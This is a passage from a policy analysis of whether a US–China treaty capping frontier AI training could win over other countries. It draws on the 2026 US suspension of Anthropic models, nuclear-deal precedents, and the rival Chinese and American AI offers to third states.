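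Politics may have played a part too. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable and that its chief executive had declined (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about security (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Either way, foreign users lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

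The legal basis was new. Commerce relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions, the first in 2009, it had told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that there was no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, which has staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

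On 26 June Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. No foreign organisation was among them. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable began to return worldwide.

Users lost Fable for almost 19 days, or about 5 per cent of a year, while Anthropic's other models kept working. The outage probably did more harm by reducing confidence (q in the condition for joining) than by interrupting service. Foreign customers learned that neither an alliance nor good behaviour protected them, and that the US government would stretch its export laws if it was worried enough. As the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out, American developers'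 main products can be suspended with little warning until Congress acts.

### What the allies did about it

The European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first users, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports.

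Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Officials had reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models everywhere and hadn't meant to target Britain or Europe (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

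Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and didn't diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

Since then, the EU and Britain have done little that reduces their dependence on American models. The EU had already presented a plan before the ban to favour European suppliers in its most sensitive cloud computing and AI contracts, but the measures still needed the approval of its parliament and member states, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, whereas a year earlier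 the Commission had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopolies, said the EU had not managed to reduce its dependence in practice (Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*).

Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies. In July a parliamentary committee cited the ban as evidence that the country could not rely on its allies for technology (Computer Weekly, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*). In October a trade body still found the government's approach too fragmented (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Britain was also trying to revive a technology deal with Washington that would promote exports of data centres and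 AI models (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

Governments kept buying from a supplier they no longer fully trusted, but that doesn't show they would join a treaty with as little trust. They had no equally good replacement, and a customer who pays by the month gives up nothing by staying. A treaty member would give up the option of training a replacement, so it would need much more confidence than a customer does.

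### Two reactors for North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor that produced plutonium, a plant to separate it, and two much larger reactors under construction. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, under which it froze all of this and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and to supply fuel oil until the first was running.

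The two sides planned to move in steps, so neither had to trust the other with everything at once. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium production before the key nuclear parts of the new reactors arrived, and would finish dismantling its old facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

| American promise | Delivery |
|---|---|
| Two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and stopped in 2003, with about a third of the work done |
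| 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | Most of it arrived, often late, until November 2002 |
| Fewer barriers to trade within three months | Small changes in 1995 and larger ones in 2000 |
| Progress towards full diplomatic relations | Neither country ever opened an embassy |

Some of the delay was North Korea's fault. It landed commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996 and fired a missile over Japan in 1998, and those two countries were paying for most of the reactors. But American politics also contributed. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and the oil programme was often short of money.

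North Korea kept the plutonium freeze, as the inspectors confirmed, but from the late 1990s it secretly sought the means to enrich uranium. The framework mostly concerned plutonium, but it also required North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment, so seeking enrichment violated it. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea and said afterwards that it had admitted the programme, which it denied. The United States and its partners stopped supplying oil the next month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in January 2003, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

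The United States had good grounds to punish the violation, but the punishment removed one of North Korea's main reasons for keeping the freeze. North Korea soon separated plutonium for about half a dozen bombs from fuel rods that inspectors had been guarding since 1994. Founders of an AI treaty could face the same choice if they caught a member with an illegal research programme while it was still obeying the limit on training.

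The framework achieved a lot while it lasted. North Korea separated no plutonium at the frozen site for eight years, and it never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

### Sanctions relief for Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to nuclear limits with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,100 and got rid of nearly all its enriched uranium. It also agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, for 15 years. These limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

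The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps, and the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. But the United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights, and most large foreign banks stayed away for fear of breaking them. Iran's national airline ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and had received three when the United States revoked the export licences.

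President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although Iran had twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water. Trump objected mostly to the deal itself, because its limits would expire and it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its armed allies.

The European parties wanted to keep their promises to Iran. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a special channel for payments to Iran. European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth far more to them. The payment channel completed one transaction before it closed in 2023. A third state could face the same problem if several governments guarantee its access to AI but the chips and models all depend on one of them.

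Iran waited a year, then began exceeding the limits in stages. It cited a clause that let it reduce its compliance if the others failed to deliver, but Western governments called these steps violations. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions, and in October Iran declared the deal's restrictions over. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Iran was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that May.

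The 2015 Iran nuclear deal protected Iran much less than it protected the other parties. If any of them complained that Iran was cheating, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that vote. This made punishment quick and almost certain. Iran had no comparable way to make the others deliver, so its only real remedy was to enrich more. A country that joined the 2025 draft AI agreement would have even less recourse, because it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

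Neither the Agreed Framework nor the Iran deal was a treaty approved by the US Senate, which made them easier for a new president to abandon. Senate approval would make an AI treaty harder to abandon, but a president could still withdraw from it. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it.

### More than one supplier

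Carney's advice is the simplest protection. If two suppliers each had a 10 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the country would have only a 1 per cent chance of losing both that year. Two American companies would not offer this protection, because one government can stop both from supplying it. In late June 2026 OpenAI also limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. An American and a Chinese supplier would be much more independent.

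Even then, Washington might press its allies not to use Chinese models. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, their main supply of AI and their fallback would both depend on the US government, according to the white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

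The founders would want suppliers to be less independent of each other than the recipients would. A supplier's threat to cut off a country that breaks the treaty has little force if another supplier will step in, as France did when American law threatened India's supply of reactor fuel. The founders could agree that both would stop supplying any country they jointly found in violation. This would protect members from losing access over a quarrel with one founder, but a violator could escape punishment if either founder valued its friendship enough to refuse to find it in violation.

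### A reserve like the nuclear fuel bank

The IAEA keeps an emergency stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it, a third of it from the investor Warren Buffett, and the first uranium arrived in 2019.

A country can buy from the bank at the market price if it can't get fuel any other way. The country must have full IAEA safeguards and no unresolved safeguards case before the agency's board, but it doesn't have to give up the right to make its own fuel. No country is known to have used the bank. This may be because the bank discourages politically motivated cut-offs, or just because the ordinary market works well.

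An AI reserve could keep chips and copies of existing models in a neutral country and take over if a supplier cut off service. It would have to act much faster than the fuel bank, because a hosted model stops working as soon as service ends. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so its operator has time to apply for fuel. By the earlier estimate, serving ten million people would take several thousand chips at busy times. Five thousand H100s alone would have cost about $155 million in 2025, close to the cost of the whole fuel bank, though researchers could use the chips until an emergency.

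The fuel bank's rules favour the supplier when its interests conflict with the recipient's. A country with an open safeguards case can't draw on the reserve, so the bank protects countries from losing supply over a political quarrel, but not over an accusation that they broke safeguards. The same rule would be harder to accept in an AI reserve under the 2025 draft, because the United States and China would be the main suppliers and would also judge the accusations.

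A reserve's location alone does not guarantee access to it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China to ship uranium out of its reserve there. A reserve that used American models would have a similar problem, because the June 2026 order also required licences for moving them between foreign countries.

### Models held at home

The Surrey white paper recommends that Britain run frontier models on its own soil, rather than try to build one, to protect itself from a "foreign kill switch". A country with its own copy of the weights could keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing decided. Under a halt, the copy would also keep its value for longer. This design gives the recipient more assurance than any other, but the founders could no longer withdraw the model and would run a serious risk of misuse, as the previous section described.

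If engineers could make the hardware secure, the two sides could compromise by locking the copy inside hardware that stopped working unless the supplier renewed its licence. The length of the licence would determine how they shared the risk. With a one-year licence, a country could lose its supplier and still have months to find another. But it could also train a forbidden model on a thousand H100s in 29 days and still have up to eleven months of access left. A one-week licence would make the threat to withdraw access much stronger, but would give the recipient little more security than hosted access.

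### Money in escrow

The founders could deposit money with a neutral party, which would pay a member if the founders cut off its access without good cause. At early 2025 list prices, they would have needed to deposit $4.32 billion to cover two years of heavy use by ten million people. The member would receive nothing while its access continued, so it could not take the money and restart its programme, as it could with an upfront lump sum. But compensation would be a poor substitute for access if nobody else sold a comparable model.

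Who holds the deposit also matters. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let South Korea send $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on food and medicine. Iran released its prisoners, but after Hamas attacked Israel three weeks later, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to withhold the money for the time being.

A recipient would want compensation to start automatically when its access stopped, but then a country that lost access for cheating could collect it too. If compensation had to wait for a ruling, an innocent country might spend a year without the model or the money. Monthly payments while arbitrators considered the case would limit both problems. The founders would pay more the longer they kept up a false accusation, and a country that had cheated would be paid only until the ruling.

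### Who may suspend access

A treaty could also require a vote before anyone suspended a member's access. If suspension needed a majority of the founders and a majority of the other members, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund requires majorities of both donors and recipients, the United States and China couldn't suspend a member on their own. But a violator with enough allies could block the suspension, and the vote might come too late. Ten thousand chips could train a forbidden model in three days, before most delegates had received instructions from their governments.

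The founders would therefore probably insist on an emergency power to suspend access first and vote afterwards. If access resumed automatically unless the members voted to extend the suspension, delay would favour the recipient, whereas in the Iran deal it favoured the accusers. The length of the emergency period would matter a great deal. A 30-day power would have covered the whole June 2026 cut-off without a vote. A 14-day power would have run out on 26 June, the day Washington readmitted American organisations but not foreign ones.

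A vote would not help if national law overrode it. An American company that received an order from the Commerce Department would obey it, whatever a treaty council had decided. To make the promise binding under US law, Congress would have to limit the department's power to use export controls against members in good standing. Congress would be reluctant to do so without an exception for national security, which was the reason given in June 2026. Foreign governments would have even less chance of enforcing a Chinese promise, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

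Countries that can threaten to withhold something in return could rely less on US or Chinese law. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with the best American models and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Other European researchers disagree and want Europe to build its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Röttger's approach could work for the EU, which has a huge market and the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. But the founders would lose some of their power to punish the EU, since it could retaliate against a justified suspension of access as easily as an unjustified one. Most other countries lack this leverage and would depend much more on the treaty's rules.

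## What are other countries already offered without limits on frontier AI?

China and the United States already offer other countries AI models, training, chips and money, and neither asks for limits on frontier AI in return. Each country's strictest conditions concern the other superpower. A US–China treaty that required restraint in exchange for the same things would have to compete with these offers, unless the two countries agreed to stop trying to offer better terms than each other.

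### China's organisation and its free models

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China was still setting up the organisation.

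SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 countries that had joined WAICO by August. They include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Russia and Iran. Three are in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia), and none is a major Western democracy.

WAICO members take on very few obligations. The organisation is meant to arrange training, joint research and technical cooperation, and to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Joining does not affect a country's dealings with anyone else and brings no "unnecessary" restrictions on its AI development, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The word "unnecessary" leaves room for limits later, but the functions announced so far don't include any cap on model training. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*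 (2026) lists those functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Common standards could still tie members to Chinese suppliers, because a country that builds its systems around those standards may find it expensive to switch.

China has less formal control over WAICO than it would have under the 2025 draft treaty, which would let it veto decisions. WAICO's Council decides by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, as the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so if all 38 countries ratify, a meeting would need 26 members, and 18 of them could outvote the rest, including China. But China will host the headquarters, and CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* says China will probably pay for much of the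 work, so few members are likely to vote against it on issues it cares about.

At the conference after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries equal access to AI training and other help, to prevent "new historical injustices" (KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*). China has offered 5,000 training places. If a hundred developing countries shared them equally, each could train 50 people, which could help a ministry but wouldn't create an AI industry. Academics quoted in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* disagree about how much influence Beijing will gain from WAICO.

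The free models are probably worth far more. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two Anthropic models. Anyone could download it, and it cost much less to run than the leading American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A government can use it without joining WAICO or promising China anything.

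China also tells developing countries to build AI themselves. In October a foreign ministry spokesman said that every country should gain the basic capability to develop AI independently (Li and Xie, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). A Chinese progress report published that month calls access to technology the starting point and independent development the goal. Most developing countries could make much progress towards that goal without approaching the 2025 draft's limit on training. But the draft would also ban research on more efficient training and better chips, and China would struggle to explain why countries it had urged to become independent should give up that research.

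### America's coalition and its exports

The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement.

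Partners get a place in joint projects and a chance at some American funding. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that would speed shipments of chips and minerals through customs. The system will start with a pilot in Panama. The larger attraction is presumably the goodwill of the US government, which decides who can buy advanced chips.

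A separate exports programme offers complete packages of American AI. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud computing, models and applications for a foreign market, and the government can support the proposals it selects with loans and guarantees. The buyer must accept American export controls. The order is meant to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and it sets no limit on what a buyer's own developers may train.

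In June 2026 the G7 leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). The summit began three days after Washington cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition that would set international rules, and Canada agreed. The United States could eventually offer this access in exchange for restraint, because it can withhold closed models, while China can't take back models it has already released. But the leaders were discussing who should have access, and a trusted partner could presumably still train a frontier model of its own.

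In November the United States and eight partners also took on an obligation about China, agreeing to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from the country, as the *Financial Times* reported and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* summarised.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the closest the United States came to setting general terms for access to chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. A government that brought its export controls and technology security into line with America's could raise its limit to 100,000.

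The doubling came with a clear condition, that a country keep chips and models out of the wrong hands. The country could still have used its whole allowance to train the largest model it could. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, attacked the rule as misguided. The Trump administration called it too complex and bureaucratic and dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so a government that had started rewriting its laws to qualify would have got nothing in return.

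### What the United Arab Emirates gave up for chips

The UAE's deal for American chips is the nearest thing in AI to an access-for-restraint bargain. The main Emirati company in the deal is G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi chaired by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. From 2023, large purchases of Nvidia's best chips for the UAE needed an American licence.

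| Date | What G42 or the UAE gave | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and its fund sold its shares in Chinese companies | A better chance of American approval |
| April 2024 | A security agreement backed by both governments, and the removal of Huawei equipment | $1.5 billion from Microsoft and access to its cloud services |
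| May 2025 | Promises to stop American technology leaking and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE | A plan for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus and, as Reuters reported, up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Permission for G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips |

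The exchange worked because no Chinese company could offer equally good chips in those numbers, and because Washington released the chips in batches, so the UAE still wanted the next batch after each one arrived. Releasing them gradually is much better than shipping everything at once, as Canada did when it gave India a reactor. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, got the same allowance as G42.

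However, the UAE never agreed to limit its AI. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, nearly four times the limit in the 2025 draft. The chips will let the UAE go much further. 35,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit in about 20 hours, and the same number of GB300s would take considerably less time.

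By July 2026 the terms seem to have changed again. According to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, Washington relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. If that support was the reason, the UAE earned part of its access through something unrelated to AI development.

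The UAE deal shows that a country will give up something valuable for chips and accept foreign checks on how it uses them. But a US–China treaty couldn't require the same concession, because China would be very unlikely to help create a treaty that made other countries abandon Chinese suppliers.

Washington has since applied a similar condition much more widely. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed an American licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. Some rented them in Malaysia, a WAICO member, which may now have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips.

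The rule could also make China's free offer less generous. Unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* in November said Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all foreign computing power. Chip controls therefore give America some influence over how good China's free models are.

### Countries that deal with both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Neither grouping forbids membership in the other. Brazil and Kenya, both founding members of WAICO, also took part in discussions at the June G7 summit as invited partners. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) noted in May that developing countries used Chinese AI selectively and had not endorsed Beijing's proposed institutions. Dozens have since joined one of those institutions, but joining required so little of them that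 it is weak evidence of whether they accept China's wider aims.

Some WAICO members are also careful about whose technology they use. Just before the signing, the news site Semafor spoke to African officials at a UN conference in Geneva. Cameroon was testing a small model for its civil servants on a computer from the American company IBM. Tanzania, which joined WAICO later, was developing a national model that start-ups could build on using either Chinese or American technology. The head of its technology commission said that "America leads the pack" and China was catching up.

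There are good reasons to doubt how much either power will deliver. WAICO has announced aims but little that members could spend or use, and SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities. The analyst Kyle Chan, quoted by Semafor, thinks China's AI diplomacy doesn't "have much substance". CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful but warns Europe against dismissing it.

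China may not keep giving its models away. Leaders of Chinese AI companies said in July that the government had not pressured them to stop, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but public reports indicated that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models. If it stopped, countries could keep the models they had already downloaded but would have no claim to later ones.

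American promises look uncertain for different reasons. The June 2026 cut-off showed that access can end suddenly, and Pax Silica has so far offered mostly meetings and declarations rather than money. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who supports the initiative, argues in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) that failing to build its main projects could damage faith in American leadership. He also warns Washington against treating partners as vassals.

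Both the American and Chinese offers involve dependence. A State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese promises of partnership give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. Fedasiuk, however, sees it as a strength of American technology that the costs of switching away from it "persist for decades". A government that hears both arguments has good reason to use some technology from each country.

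### Why neither can easily charge restraint alone

Suppose the United States offered a country chips and hosted models in return for a limit on training, while China kept giving its models away. The country could use the Chinese models, stay free to train its own, and wait for a better American offer. The United States would be tempted to drop the limit, because it would lose influence immediately if the country turned to China, whereas the safety gained from one more country's restraint is uncertain and shared by the whole world, including China. China would face the same temptation if it were the one demanding restraint.

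Chips are a partial exception. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. Washington and the other governments that control the supply chain, including the Dutch and Taiwanese, could probably get some restraint without China's help by offering large numbers of chips in return. So far Washington has used its power over chip supply to pull countries away from China. If it also demanded a limit on training, some countries would think it was asking too much.

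An agreement between the suppliers could matter more than a harsher penalty. The near-frontier state in the earlier example joined when the treaty's offer (A) was worth 30 units, but refused when a rival supplier cut that to 10. With the same penalty and trust, it would join only if A stayed above about 25.6, so it would refuse if it could get more than about 15 per cent of the offer's value elsewhere.

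### What a joint supplier agreement would have to contain

The founders would have to agree on what to withhold from countries that refused restraint. The list would need to cover at least advanced chips, the machines that make them, large amounts of rented computing power and access to the best hosted models. The founders would also need to require the same limit on training, because a country could otherwise go to whichever founder demanded less restraint.

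Each founder would then have to promise not to supply anything the other had refused to supply on treaty grounds, at least without consulting it first. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar rule for some exports. Both founders would have to consent to any exemption, or each would start exempting friendly countries. To check compliance, the two governments would have to show each other records of who had bought chips and how many. Companies would regard these records as commercial secrets, and intelligence agencies would want to see them.

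The hardest question is what to do about the conditions the US already places on access to chips. Under current American rules, a country could accept the treaty's training limit and still be denied chips because its data centres served Chinese companies. China would have little reason to help enforce a treaty that left those rules in place. But the US uses them to slow China's AI development and probably wouldn't give them up unless the treaty limited China's AI just as firmly.

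A narrower agreement might be easier. Each founder could keep its own security conditions and promise only not to sell anything on the list to a country that refused the training limit. The United States could still turn away a buyer with close ties to China, and China could still sell to that buyer if the buyer had accepted the limit. The two would still compete for influence, but neither could do so by offering listed items without requiring the limit.

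Even this would look like a cartel to many third states. It would be the kind of collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe in the nuclear case, but harder to defend in public, because China has spent years condemning technological monopolies. In Shanghai, Xi told other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China could reply that it was accepting the same limit. It might also have to give the other members of WAICO some say over the terms, which would be difficult if the United States wanted only the two founders to make decisions.

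### Would companies and open-weight models undercut it?

Companies would have strong reasons to undercut the agreement. Nvidia wants customers, and Moonshot and its rivals release their models partly to win users abroad. The US and Chinese governments can punish a company for an illegal sale, but an open-weight release reaches countries outside the treaty without any sale.

If development continued, the suppliers' agreement would therefore have to cover open-weight releases above some level of ability. China would give up more than the United States, because free models are the best part of what it offers other countries. If Beijing decides to restrict its most advanced models anyway, for commercial or security reasons, it would give up much less. China and the United States would also need France, and any other country whose companies release strong models, to accept the same rule.

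A halt would stop new frontier releases, but the models already released would remain free for everyone. Countries would need chips to run those models, so chips would be a better reward for joining than hosted access.

Just holding a model as large as Kimi K3 in memory takes at least 18 H100 chips, more than the 16 that the 2025 draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Users could compress the model further, keep part of it in slower memory or choose a smaller one, with some loss of speed or quality. But a government that wanted to serve millions of people would need thousands of chips, which it would have to buy or rent.

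The agreement would therefore be most effective if it focused on chips, and it might be easier to reach soon than later. Chinese developers are short of computing power themselves, so China would lose little by promising not to sell advanced chips to countries that refused restraint. It would lose much more if its chipmakers caught up and started looking for customers abroad.

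## Which countries would accept such a bargain, and which would refuse?

Most countries would probably accept, because they would give up very little by agreeing to a limit on frontier training. The doubtful cases are the few that could soon train a forbidden model, alone or together, such as India, France, Japan and South Korea. Governments have said much about access to AI and who should write the rules, but much less about whether they would accept a cap on training, so predicting their answers is partly guesswork.

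### Would nearly every country join?

Scher and colleagues predict that a coalition led by the United States and China could "attract nearly all other states". They expect governments to sign once they understand the risks.

The prediction assumes that both founders are very worried about superintelligence. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist" scheme to control AI (León, *Trump rejeita limitar IA e critica governança global da tecnologia*, 2026). Other leaders at the meeting called for stronger safeguards (Euronews, *Líderes exigem mais salvaguardas para a IA na ONU*, 2026). For now, the United States is a bigger obstacle than most third states.

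If the United States and China both did want a treaty, other countries would find it hard to resist. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) points out that a superpower's strategy can suffer if it drives important partners into its rival's camp. Middle powers get some of their influence from this risk, and they would lose that influence if the two superpowers ran a treaty together.

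The declarations from international AI summits are the closest thing to a vote on the subject. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) counts how often each declaration mentions AI safety.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the declaration, besides the EU | Mentions of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 6 |
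| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 | 0 |

The numbers exaggerate the pattern, because only a small group of leaders took part in the session that produced the Seoul declaration. Still, the text that won the widest support from governments was voluntary and did not contain the word "safety". The 92 countries that supported it might not sign a binding limit.

### Countries with no frontier programme

In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the meeting produced a plan to link existing governance efforts, which could not bind the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested that by 2027 countries should at least share terminology, comparable risk categories and a way to report incidents.

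African officials told journalists in Geneva about small national models and a choice between American and Chinese suppliers. An African "AI factory" initiative is developing models in African languages and pricing its services in local currencies. Projects like these probably need far less computing power than the 2025 draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit would hardly restrict these countries. They lack chips, money and a say in the rules, all of which the founders could offer.

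The draft treaty's ban on research into more efficient training could be a real loss for countries with few chips, which have more to gain from efficient methods than a country with a million chips. The founders would need to exempt some of that research, which would weaken the treaty, or offer enough computing power to make up for the loss.

### India and Brazil

India used the February 2026 summit to move the discussion from the dangers of frontier models to the use of AI in farming, health care and schools. It also announced a target of 100,000 AI chips by the end of the year. If these chips were as fast as H100s and were used together, they could reach the draft's training limit in about seven hours. India therefore has much more to give up than most developing countries.

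India also wants AI governance discussed at the United Nations. Its minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said so in Geneva, where he also said that developing countries had to close large gaps in capacity before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). A council of only the US and China would be hard to reconcile with that position, especially for a country that has refused for more than fifty years to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has two classes of member.

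At the same time, India has moved closer to Washington. On 20 February, on the sidelines of its own summit, it joined Pax Silica. After the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June, Indian officials asked for a promise that this would not happen to them. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics ministry, said the Americans had given "an assurance" that they would not cut off access once they had provided it (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*). Foreign users were still locked out when he said this, so the assurance probably did little for India's confidence (q), but India clearly values the access.

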